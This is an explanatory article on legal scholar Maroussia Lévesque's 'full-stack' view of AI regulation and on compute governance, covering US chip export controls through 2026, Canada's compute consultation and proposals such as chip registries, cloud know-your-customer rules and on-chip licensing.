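# Maroussia Lévesque on governing AI through compute and hardware

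## Who Lévesque is and what the physical layer of AI consists of

Maroussia Lévesque is a Canadian legal scholar who studies how governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) and how much say companies have in that regulation. She has taught at Queen's University in Ontario since 2026. Her paper "Full-Stack AI Regulation" is named after the AI stack, the industry's term for the layers an AI product depends on: chips, data centres and cloud services, models, and applications.

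The physical layer of the AI stack consists of chips, the data centres that house them and the cloud services that rent them out. Compute governance means using control over this layer, or information about it, to pursue AI policy goals. A government can do this through export controls, which require permission to send advanced chips abroad, or know-your-customer rules, which require cloud providers to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power.

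### From the foreign ministry to the law faculty

Lévesque earned a first degree in computation arts in 2007 and a law degree in 2012, then clerked for the chief justice of the Quebec Court of Appeal. According to the CV she posted in July 2026, she joined Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, as a policy analyst in 2018 and became a senior analyst in 2019. She drafted the ministry's AI foreign policy and strategy, led consultations with companies, researchers and other departments, and supported Canada's G7 presidency on AI matters. Queen's Law credits her with leading the ministry's work on AI and human rights.

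Lévesque helped set up the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, in 2020, and researched the European Union's AI Act for Amnesty International in 2022. Between 2021 and 2023 she taught a three-day course on the geopolitics of new technologies at the Canadian Foreign Service Institute. In 2025 she was a research fellow at the AI Now Institute in New York, where she studied the corporate governance of the leading AI laboratories.

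She completed her doctorate, *AI Governance: Towards a Polycentric Model*, at Harvard Law School in 2026. "Polycentric" usually describes a system with several centres of decision, none in charge of all the others. In the abstract on her profile page, Harvard Law School's *Maroussia Lévesque*, she describes present AI governance as siloed, duplicated and badly divided among those involved. She proposes to picture it as a spiderweb, which departs from the usual meaning of "polycentric" by putting states in the middle, where they arbitrate among many interests. She says she aims to give governments the tools to act as "stewards of the public good".

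The dissertation's abstract does not mention hardware. The dissertation is about who should govern AI, which is a different question from how far down the stack the law should reach. The two questions are connected in practice, since a state can hardly arbitrate among companies that its rules don't cover, and many of the companies behind an AI product are unknown to its users.

### One query, from application to chip

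When someone asks ChatGPT for a recipe on a phone, the phone does very little of the computing. The user sees the application, the program that accepts the question and displays the reply. OpenAI runs this application, but many firms build theirs on someone else's models.

The application passes the text to a model, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) used to turn the question into an answer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French firm Mistral develop models. Here the same firm supplies both the application and the model, which makes it easy to mistake the two for one thing.

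The model runs on a machine that the developer often rents from a cloud provider. The OECD's 2025 study *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* divides the operators of AI computing into three groups. Governments fund some facilities, mostly for academic or military use. Some companies build private clusters for their own work. "Public" clouds are businesses that rent computing to anyone, and the largest are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Their competitors include Oracle, which signed a $300 billion deal to supply OpenAI with computing power, and smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda Labs, which rent out only AI computing.

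The cloud service runs in a data centre, a building full of connected computers with the power supply and cooling to keep them going. The query may reach it through a submarine cable. Five technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft) accounted for 69% of the cable capacity in use by 2021, up from less than 10% before 2012. Electricity is a data centre's main running cost, and the industry often measures a centre's size in megawatts rather than in floor space or number of machines. Cooling can also use a lot of water, so local supplies of electricity and water affect where companies build. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have bought stakes in energy suppliers or signed long-term contracts with them.

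The arithmetic happens on chips. An ordinary processor performs tasks largely one after another, which is too slow for modern AI. A graphics processing unit (GPU), first designed for video games, carries out many calculations at once. The American company Nvidia dominates the GPU market, partly because of CUDA, the software that AI programs use to run on its chips. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have also designed their own chips, each for a narrower purpose.

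Nvidia designs its chips and sends the designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. For AI chips, that foundry nearly always belongs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML, the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet machines. These stages of the supply chain depend on a handful of companies, as OECD estimates from 2024 and 2025 show.

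| Part of the physical layer | Leading firms | Estimated position |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Over 60% of the world market together |
| Design of GPUs for AI | Nvidia | Over 80% |
| Contract manufacture of chips | TSMC | Over 60% of all chips, about 90% of the most advanced |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | SK Hynix | Over 50% |
| Chip-design software | Cadence, Synopsys, Arm | Over 60% together |
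| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Sole supplier |

In China, by contrast, the OECD puts Nvidia's share of AI chips in 2025 at 54% and the domestic company Huawei's at 28%. It suggests that American restrictions may split the Chinese market from the rest.

The layers describe functions, and one company can perform several of them. Google designs chips, runs data centres, rents out cloud services, trains models and offers the Gemini assistant to the public. Investments also link companies in different layers. Amazon put a further $4 billion into Anthropic in November 2024, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud its main training partner. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and has agreed to buy, through 2032, any capacity CoreWeave cannot sell. ASML, at the bottom of the chain, owns part of Mistral, near the top. A rule for "cloud providers" therefore also applies to some of the largest model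 developers, and may give them a reason to move an activity from one arm of the business to another.

### Compute, FLOP, training and inference

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, together with the hardware that supplies it. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* similarly defines it as the computational resources AI systems need to process data, run algorithms and train models. The AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) lists compute, data and skilled labour as key ingredients of large-scale AI.

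Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points. A model's training compute is the total FLOP needed to train it, however long that takes. This is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works.

Training sets a model's parameters. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. In inference, the finished model applies those parameters to new input, such as the request for a recipe. Training needs thousands of chips that work in parallel and constantly exchange data. An inference job is smaller, but a user is waiting for it, so speed and cost per answer matter more.

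Models process text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. Engineers use the rule of thumb that inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because working out how to adjust each parameter takes roughly another 4.

Take an imaginary model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) and a training set of 10 trillion tokens (10¹³). Training it takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the job lasts a little over 17 days. An answer of 500 tokens takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 500, or 10¹⁴ FLOP, which is a quarter of a second's arithmetic for one of those chips. The training run thus equals about 60 billion answers. That sounds like an inexhaustible number, but a service that gives a billion answers a day would get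 through it in two months. (The sum leaves out the cost of reading the question. It also assumes that every parameter works on every token, which is not true of all models.)

Training a model takes a large amount of computing before release. Each later use of the model, called inference, takes very little, but over a popular model's life inference can easily use more computing in total than training did. This matters to lawyers because a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which legal duties apply, generally counts only training.

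Demand for compute has grown quickly. According to the OECD, computing power doubled about every two years from 1950 to 2010 and has doubled about every six months since. Electricity use has also risen. The OECD cites an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 50 gigawatt-hours, about as much as San Francisco uses in three days. It also cautions that the trend could change, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reportedly built an effective model with far less compute than its rivals.

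### What Lévesque has written about compute

Compute is a small part of Lévesque's work. Her July 2026 CV lists five peer-reviewed or law-review publications, the oldest of them a 2014 survey of stem cell research policy, and only "Full-Stack AI Regulation" refers to the stack in its title. Her current projects at Queen's concern the corporate structure of AI laboratories, the environmental effects of AI and judges' use of AI. The environmental project could well involve data centres, although Queen's Law does not mention them. Her profile from her time as a fellow at Harvard's Weatherhead Center lists interests including corporate governance, geopolitics and innovation policy, but not compute.

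The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard internet research centre where Lévesque is an affiliate, has published notices of two of her articles on related subjects. *Boardroom Drama at OpenAI Portends a Looming AI Monoculture* (2023) describes an article in which she urged governments to curb the concentration of AI power in a few companies. *Smoke and Mirrors* (2025) introduces her law-review article on who controls AI regulation. Both subjects are relevant to the concentrated supply chain described above, but neither notice includes her views on chips, data centres or cloud rental.

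Lévesque may have contributed more directly. In the summer of 2024, the Canadian government consulted the public on how to spend $2 billion it had set aside for AI compute, and heard from more than 1,000 participants. In her CV, Lévesque lists a brief from that year to the responsible department's "AI Consultation". The date and department fit, but she does not specify that compute was the topic.

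"Full-Stack AI Regulation" has probably had earlier titles. The paper is absent from an older CV that Lévesque seems to have written in late 2024. On 27 May 2025 she shared a "Proto-paper on Full-Stack AI Governance" on the social network Bluesky and invited comments. In her September 2025 CV she listed no full-stack paper, but she did list a work in progress called "Hallucinating Deregulation". Its link appears to lead to the same entry on SSRN, an online archive of scholarly drafts, as the link for "Full-Stack AI Regulation" in her 2026 CV. She notes no change of title in either CV. The title "Hallucinating Deregulation" would suit her interests that autumn. The Berkman Klein Center's *Don’t be fooled. The US is regulating AI* (2025) summarises a newspaper article in which she and Sacha Alanoca called the story of American deregulation a misconception.

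In July 2026 she described the paper as under peer review. In November 2026 the Berkman Klein Center still listed no journal for it in her online profile, so it is best treated as a draft whose argument may change.

Gorwa and Veale also use the phrase in *Full Stack AI Governance*, a talk about a book in progress. They apply it to the rules that public bodies and private firms are developing across the stack, with a focus on preventing misuse. Read literally, full-stack regulation means law that considers every layer of the AI stack together. This is an interpretation of Lévesque's title, and she is not on record as giving that definition.

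## Lévesque's case for looking at every layer of AI regulation

In October 2025, Lévesque and Sacha Alanoca argued in the Guardian that the United States regulates AI despite its free-market language. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary, they wrote that the Biden and Trump administrations both "have a track record of heavily shaping AI systems in their own way". They ended by recommending more transparency with the public.

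President Trump encouraged the impression that the United States was not regulating AI when he promised, in an executive order of January 2025, to remove "barriers to American leadership in artificial intelligence". *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes*, a libertarian opinion piece in Reason, complained that he was letting Biden's export controls take effect anyway. Lévesque and Alanoca therefore agree with some people who want much less regulation that the United States does regulate AI.

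The Harvard and Queen's summaries of Lévesque's work leave out what "Full-Stack AI Regulation" claims about chips, data centres or cloud access. Her case for looking at every layer has to be inferred from that paper's title and her shorter public statements.

### The argument step by step

A reasonable reconstruction is this:

1. A government regulates AI when it uses binding rules to steer how people build, sell or use AI systems, whether or not those rules mention AI in their titles.
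2. The Biden and Trump administrations both shaped AI systems heavily.
3. They did much of this through binding rules on layers that users never see, such as chips and data centres.
4. Anyone who looks only for laws on models and applications will miss those rules and conclude that the United States has deregulated AI.
5. Citizens cannot judge or contest rules that they don't recognise as rules.
6. Therefore, an account of AI regulation should cover every layer of the stack, and governments should be more open about what they do there.

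The claim about the two administrations and the call for transparency come from Lévesque and Alanoca. The other steps are an attempt to connect these two points with the idea of a full stack. Lévesque may define regulation differently or rely on other examples.

The definition of regulation matters because "shaping" is a much wider word that also covers research grants. Nelson (2026), in *The mirage of AI deregulation*, describes the Trump administration's approach as a form of hyper-regulation, and includes investment in private firms, immigration controls and research funding among its tools. If all of these count as regulation, hardly any government has ever left an industry unregulated, and it is unsurprising that the United States regulates AI. Export controls meet the narrower test in the first step, because a company that ships a listed chip without a licence breaks the law.

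In 2000, Yochai Benkler divided internet governance into three layers. An article on Lawfare starts from his framework and describes an AI stack that extends below the hardware to materials and energy. The article does not present this scheme as definitive, because the field changes so quickly. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which cites Lévesque's 2024 work, argues for a taxonomy of AI regulation on the grounds that a stable set of categories can outlast changes of government. American chip policy since 2022 is a good test of that claim.

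### Chip controls under two presidents

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Freethink's *Governing AGI* describes as the first permanent export control statute since the Cold War. Cremean (2026), in *AI Export Controls*, reads the Act as authorising controls on "dual-use" technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, and counts commercial AI among them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules and issues licences.

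In October 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of high-performance GPUs and some chip-making tools. The limits on chips depended on both how fast a chip could calculate and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for Chinese customers with slower connections. In October 2023, BIS dropped the test of connection speed and relied on computing performance, both in total and relative to the chip's area, so the restrictions then covered the A800 and H800. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, to make resale to China harder. Nvidia's redesign is fairly direct evidence that the Biden administration shaped AI hardware, if not AI systems as a whole.

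Restrictions on other parts of the supply chain followed. According to Freethink, the United States persuaded the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023 to stop selling some chip-making equipment. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory to its export controls, so Samsung and Micron needed licences to ship it to China.

The broadest measure was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of Biden's term. It sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in 18 allied countries faced few limits, most other countries faced caps on the number of chips they could import, and China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes remained largely shut out. The rule also required licences to export the most powerful "closed" models, whose developers keep the parameters private. It thus covered two layers of the AI stack, chips and models, and nearly every country. *The United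 States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (2025), published in The Regulatory Review, says the rule made the United States one of the first countries to regulate AI through export controls.

In May 2025, just before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. This was deregulation by ordinary standards, but the older restrictions on China stayed. The administration also began to promote exports to other countries. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the administration's new priority as selling the "American AI technology stack" (chips, data storage and foundation models) around the world.

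In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on China itself. It had previously applied a presumption of refusal to licences for advanced chips. Exporters still needed a licence, but for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, BIS would now review applications case by case, provided that sellers showed, among other things, that American customers would not face shortages.

Policy tightened again in November 2026. A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could still rent them in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and use them over the internet. BIS (2026) described its new rule as a way to stop companies getting round the existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements" in third countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, advanced chips now need a licence if they are for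 a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

The same rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It reached factories as well. When a chip comes from a designer that BIS has not approved, the companies that make or package it must presume that it falls under the controls, and they now have fewer ways to show otherwise. The law firm dates the rule's entry into force to 19 November. (Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) has it taking effect after 90 days, but the law firm is the better authority.)

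This history bears out Lévesque and Alanoca's claim about both administrations, including in the year after they made it. By late 2026 the American rules covered chip design, manufacture, sale, data centres and remote rental. Washington has also loosened and tightened the rules several times, so saying only that it regulates AI gives little idea of how strictly.

These controls also don't cover the whole stack, and no single government controls every layer of it. According to another Lawfare article, China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths and leads in batteries, power generation and building electricity grids. American export controls can't restrict what China already makes for itself.

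### Whom a chip licence protects

The main objection is that export controls have nothing to do with what most people mean by regulating AI. If a biased hiring program rejects a job applicant in Ohio, a rule that kept GPUs out of Shanghai gives her no right to an explanation, an appeal or compensation, and it places no duty on the company that sold the program. BIS justifies its rules by national security, the purpose for which Congress gave it these powers.

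People who complain that the United States has deregulated AI usually have the applicant's kind of protection in mind, and chip licences don't address that complaint. Chip controls and deregulation can also coexist. Nelson describes a "One Rule" executive order with which the Trump administration aims to override state authority over AI. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count over 1,200 AI bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. A federal government that restricts chips while trying to displace state laws is adding rules at the bottom of the stack and removing them nearer the top. It could also point to the chip rules as proof that it takes AI seriously.

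Curl and Rozenshtein have a related worry that the media call all the state bills "AI legislation", though the bills dealt with matters as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI systems. The shared label makes it harder for lawyers, policymakers and the public to understand the issues. Applying it to export controls as well would seem to make that worse.

The best reply is to keep the broad term and note the differences alongside it. Curl and Rozenshtein's subtitle separates where, why and how to intervene, and the same approach works for chips.

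| Rule | Layer | Who must act | Whom it chiefly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to export advanced chips to China | Chips | Exporters | The United States, as a matter of national security |
| Licence for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | Data centres and cloud services | Chip suppliers and data-centre operators | The United States, as a matter of national security |
| Ban on biased automated decisions | Applications | Companies that sell or use the software | People affected by the decisions |

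Other industries are also regulated in more than one way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, oversees reactor safety and licenses exports of nuclear material. Most people would call both regulation while recognizing that they are different activities.

There is also a practical reason to call export controls regulation. If scholars of AI regulation leave them to specialists in trade and security, they will overlook the rules that get the least public scrutiny. Americans expect an agency to publish a proposed regulation, invite comments and defend the result in court if someone sues, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export-control decisions from those requirements. BIS issued the November 2026 rule as an "interim final rule", which can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. These rules still affect the public, since they influence who can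 build large AI systems and where.

The reply justifies studying export controls as AI regulation, but the fact that Washington regulates AI does not show that deregulation is a misconception in every sense of the word. Lévesque and Alanoca refute the claim that Washington leaves the AI industry alone, but not the complaint that it leaves people unprotected from AI products, which may well be right.

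### Who writes the rules

In "Smoke and Mirrors?", Lévesque asks whether the people who control AI regulation are the ones we want in charge. According to the Berkman Klein Center, the remedies she discusses would make the public sector more capable, draw better on private expertise and widen the range of policies under consideration. In the Queen's Law article *New professor probes AI's power dynamics*, she says a handful of companies "write the rules, enforce guardrails" and decide which harms count, while sharing information only as they see fit.

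Chip controls let a government tell some of the richest companies in the world what they may sell and to whom, but the government has to know enough to write a rule that works. Nvidia designed new chips to fit within the 2022 limits, and BIS took about a year to respond. Under the November 2026 rule, officials will have to judge when a data centre supplies "significant" computing power, and the companies will hold much of the evidence. Both examples support stronger public capacity, although Lévesque is not on record as making this argument about chips.

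Lévesque has also warned that a capable government can have too much freedom. In the extract in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Regulation Should Not Be a Blank Cheque for Government* (2023), she and Florian Martin-Bariteau object that Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which never became law, left too much undefined and gave the responsible minister the powers of "judge, jury and executioner". They wanted strong, well-resourced regulators, independent of the government of the day.

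American export controls would do badly by that standard. According to a BIS press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November 2026 rule. Controls on AI models are even harder to follow. A speaker on ChinaTalk said that the Trump administration was not enforcing Biden's model controls but had introduced its own, and that it was hard to tell "without seeing the letter" how these would apply to customers who use a model over the internet. If an expert cannot work out what the government has ordered, ordinary citizens have little chance of doing so. Nelson similarly says that the administration's AI policy in general puts executive discretion ahead of public accountability.

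This helps to explain how Lévesque can propose in her dissertation that states be at the centre of AI governance and still distrust ministers with open-ended powers. The two positions are compatible if the state acts through independent bodies that publish what they do. The summary of the Guardian article gives no details of the transparency she and Alanoca want. For chips, BIS could start by publishing the letters that impose new controls and regular figures on which licences it grants and refuses.

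### Canada's compute consultation and her brief

Governments can also act on the physical layer by paying for more of it. In June 2024, the Government of Canada (2024) opened a consultation on a fund to help Canadian researchers and companies obtain compute, and on a longer-term strategy to build capacity in the country. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, asked the public 13 questions about access to compute, "sovereign and sustainable" capacity and long-term priorities, and took submissions until 6 September.

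In ISED's *What We Heard Report* (2024), 45% of the AI firms and developers surveyed named high cost as a barrier to getting compute. Many companies were tied to one cloud provider and faced steep price rises as they grew. Only 25% of researchers named cost, since they can use public machines free of charge, but 43% named limited availability. Some participants said that long waits could lead researchers to change their projects to suit the machines. Access to compute is a different kind of public capacity from a regulator's expertise, but the two can overlap, since academics who cannot get enough compute will struggle to check what companies say about their largest models.

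Lévesque's 2024 brief to ISED was probably a response to this consultation. Her CV links the brief to the website of Abundant Intelligences, an Indigenous-led group she collaborates with, and the web address refers to a response to ISED's AI consultation. The brief may therefore have been a joint submission. Abundant Intelligences is a six-year research programme, begun in March 2023, on how to bring Indigenous knowledge and AI together.

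There is no record of what the brief asked for. ISED approached 19 Indigenous organisations for the compute consultation and heard from 11. A later ISED application form, *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres*, requires companies to explain how their projects would benefit Indigenous communities, for example through ownership or joint development. There is no evidence that this requirement is connected to the brief.

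The strategy that followed leaves a gap that a full-stack analysis would reveal. In *Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*, MacMillan objects that the strategy puts infrastructure on Canadian soil without settling who controls the hardware, where it comes from or who can see the data. The November 2026 rule strengthens this objection. As Morrison Foerster describe it, the rule would seem to apply to a Montreal data centre that rented significant computing power on advanced American chips to a Chinese-owned company. Officials in Washington would decide whether to grant the licence, even if Canadian taxpayers had helped pay for the building.

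## How Sastry, Heim and others would govern AI through compute

Export controls show that a government can influence AI by controlling chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out what else governments could do with that power. They argue that compute is the easiest ingredient of AI to regulate, and describe twelve ways of using it. They credit a 2018 paper by Hwang as an early version of the idea, but later supporters and critics usually start from their paper.

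Five of the 19 authors then worked at OpenAI, which many of the proposals would affect. The 19 disagreed about which of the twelve mechanisms, if any, would be desirable, so the paper is better read as a list of options than as a programme.

Regulators in most industries concentrate on finished products. Sastry and colleagues expect that AI will need such rules too, but doubt they would prevent the worst harms. A copy of a model needs fairly little compute to run, so nobody can find every copy, and thieves may steal a model that its developer never released. Some harms also spread far beyond where the model is used, as when it helps to design a dangerous virus. They therefore want governments to watch development as well, and training a leading model is hard to hide. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) report in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that the compute used to train leading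 systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years.

### Why hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties of compute. One is that it is detectable, because large-scale training needs a large building. A data centre like the one that trained GPT-4 probably draws more than 100 megawatts, and only about 140 of that size existed in 2023. Satellites can photograph these buildings, but the pictures don't show whether the computers inside are training a model or forecasting the weather.

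Compute is also excludable, meaning its owner can keep others from using it. To use an AI chip, someone must own or rent it, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it. Data and algorithms are much harder to take back once published, because copying them costs almost nothing. For example, the American government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. The 10,000 chips that trained the imaginary model described earlier could do about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days, which limits what their owner could have trained in that time.

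Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, and new competitors can't appear quickly because extreme ultraviolet lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop. This concentration strengthens the other three properties because governments have fewer companies to watch.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute against the other ingredients of AI and against the finished model. The ratings are their own judgments, not measurements.

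| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The low scores for trained models point to a weakness in the whole approach. Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips to the centrifuges that enrich uranium, but admit that the comparison fails once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters). Someone with the design of a nuclear bomb still needs the uranium, whereas someone with the weights can skip the expensive training and run the model on far fewer chips. Controls on training compute are therefore most effective before a model leaks or its developer releases it.

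Detectability may not last either. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with the most advanced models. Sastry and colleagues anticipated the problem and argued that efficiency helps everyone, so the developers with the most chips should stay ahead as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. That argument reasonably supports controls on the most capable models, but it does not address older capabilities that become cheap enough for anyone to reproduce.

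### Four ways to use the hardware

The twelve mechanisms serve three purposes: knowing who is developing and using advanced AI (visibility), influencing who gets compute and for what (allocation), and preventing or punishing violations of the rules (enforcement).

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale, from deployable now to speculative. Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work, not on tests, so they depend partly on the inventors' claims about their own designs. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

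A chip registry would improve visibility. Suppose a factory in Taiwan gives every AI chip an identity number. Nvidia reports selling one chip to a server maker, which reports selling it to a data centre in Malaysia. Two years later, an inspector asks the data centre to produce the chip. If it can't, the inspector knows whom to question about smuggling.

The numbers would have to be cheap to add and hard to fake, and Sastry and colleagues leave open how to achieve this. The scale is manageable, though, since by their estimate AI chips for data centres made up only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. Ansari rates a registry as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

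A registry shows who owns a chip, but most AI developers rent. A know-your-customer rule for cloud providers covers those renters. If an unknown company asked to rent 20,000 GPUs for three months, the provider would find out who owned the company, who ran it and what it wanted the chips for. It could then track the chip-hours it already counts for billing, without looking at the customer's data or code. President Biden ordered identity checks on foreign customers in his October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

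The compute rule in Biden's order was aimed at customers who rented enough compute to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. Sastry and colleagues say this would cost at least $100 million, so the rule would not affect individuals, university laboratories or start-ups. The inputs in their footnote give a much higher figure. An Nvidia H100 chip at 30% of its peak speed does about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or just over 10¹⁸ an hour. A job of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 94 million chip-hours, which at $5.60 each comes to some $520 million. The $100 million figure fits a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, their estimate for GPT-4. The higher cost strengthens their point about ordinary users, at least at 2024 prices.

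Ansari rates know-your-customer rules as near-term too. Checking one customer is easy, but a customer whom one provider turns away can try others, some of which will be abroad, or split the job among several. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, which compares nine areas of AI policy, finds strong benefits from international governance of compute providers. Know-your-customer rules also don't cover a company that trains models in its own data centres.

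Public compute for researchers is a form of allocation. A university team that models crop yields may be unable to pay commercial prices, so the government gives it time on a public machine. Heim and colleagues cite the pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource as an example. Ansari's list doesn't rate public compute because it covers monitoring, verification and enforcement. Governments can already provide public compute, so the debate is about whether they should. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that many economists would rather governments hand out money than goods, and that researchers need skilled staff to use the machines.

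Governments could also slow AI development through how compute is allocated. Sastry and colleagues discuss a "compute reserve" that would buy most of the leading AI chips and release them gradually, much as a central bank manages the money supply. They concede that society seldom trusts policymakers to control the pace of an entire technical field.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms would enforce rules through the chip itself. In one design, a security circuit on the chip holds a digitally signed licence that expires unless a regulator renews it. If the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops. One version would cut the chip's performance to 1% of normal. Another would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

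The difficulty is therefore protecting the circuit from an owner who has the chip and wants to disable it, not finding space for it on the chip. Ansari says such off-switches are plausible but still need research and development, since no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop these mechanisms and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. Perfect security may not be necessary. For treaties, Ansari would accept hardware that shows signs of tampering, so that inspectors could catch a government that had interfered with its chips.

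The mechanisms that would most help an international treaty are also the least developed. For now, the hardware can help governments find out who has compute, but they still restrict its use through older methods, such as refusing an export licence or having a cloud provider close an account.

### Privacy, power and American control

Sastry and colleagues concede many of the objections. Cloud records can expose trade secrets and private information, and a regulator that gathered them from every leading laboratory would attract spies. They propose to exempt small-scale computing and to check only those who buy large amounts directly. Future technology might also let a chip send the regulator a single bit, meaning "compliant" or "not compliant".

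These safeguards should work reasonably well for registries and know-your-customer rules, which mostly concern large companies. They should work less well for monitoring what a chip computes, because the technology to do that privately isn't ready. Ansari also expects some conflict to remain, since inspectors can confirm less when developers conceal more.

Control over compute could also concentrate power. Sastry and colleagues warn that large companies might capture the regulator, that governments might suppress dissent and that hackers might take over a remote off-switch. They want the law to limit which controls a regulator may impose and what information it may demand. They also suggest public comment on proposed rules, judicial review, protection for whistle-blowers and a review of all controls at least once a year. American export controls, the most important compute policy now in force,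 lack some of these protections.

*Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), puts the United States' share of the high-performance computing used to train advanced AI at about three-quarters. This gives other countries a further reason to worry, because if they depend on machines elsewhere, the owners set the prices and rules and decide whether to switch off access.

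On-chip controls would extend that power to machines a country has bought and installed at home. Vipra argues in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* that the United States could impose them on the whole world as a condition of export. Other countries couldn't verify that the United States wasn't making unmonitored chips for itself. Vipra also expects governments to find new uses for the controls, as when police acquire facial recognition to look for missing children and then use it for mass surveillance. The controls might also backfire by encouraging China to build its own chips.

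Sastry and colleagues accept that restrictions can push countries towards separate supply chains. Huawei's share of China's AI chip market fits Vipra's prediction, although China had its own reasons to invest in chips. One proposed answer to the problem of American control is to require several governments to approve a large training run before the chips will start it. Ansari considers this speculative and notes that even the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot switch off a country's reactors.

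Sharing compute more widely would also help. Sastry and colleagues suggest reserving some capacity for poorer countries at a subsidised price, but the owner could still withdraw that capacity. Panellists at an event reported by Duke University preferred that countries pool their resources and run the machines together. Pooling would give these countries more say over access, but they would probably still have to buy American-designed chips, so Vipra's objection to on-chip controls would still apply.

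Compute governance faces legal obstacles even within the United States. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would do the verifying, how they would keep the information safe and whether collecting it would violate privacy or property rights. They recall that in 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple help it get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple objected, and the FBI paid someone else to break in before a court could rule, so it remained unsettled whether the government can force a company to give it this kind of access.

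Their answer is to collect very little information, such as whether a training run passed a compute threshold, or snapshots of the model's weights. The snapshots are an odd example of collecting little, since the weights are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets. Ansari describes a proposal by Shavit in which the chip would compute a cryptographic hash of each snapshot, a short code that would let an inspector check the weights later without the laboratory handing them over at the start.

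Bernabei and colleagues were also encouraged by the cooperative attitude of American AI companies, but voluntary promises from 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence of how those companies would respond to a binding rule. Bernabei's team was more cautious about international agreement. The IAEA's statute came into force 11 years after the first American proposal to control nuclear material, and they doubted that governments had that long for AI. They nonetheless concluded that the main constraint was political rather than technological, though Ansari's ratings suggest that it is both for on-chip controls.

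### Where Lévesque fits

Safety researchers such as Heim like the concentrated chip supply chain because it makes rules easier to enforce. Writers on market power think the concentration is a problem. The AI Now Institute, where Lévesque was a fellow in 2025, shares the second view, and Vipra co-wrote its 2023 report on compute. Haydn Belfield belongs to both groups, since he wrote about compute and antitrust law before becoming a lead author of the 2024 paper. Enforcing rules and reducing concentration can conflict, because more competition in chips would leave regulators with more companies to watch.

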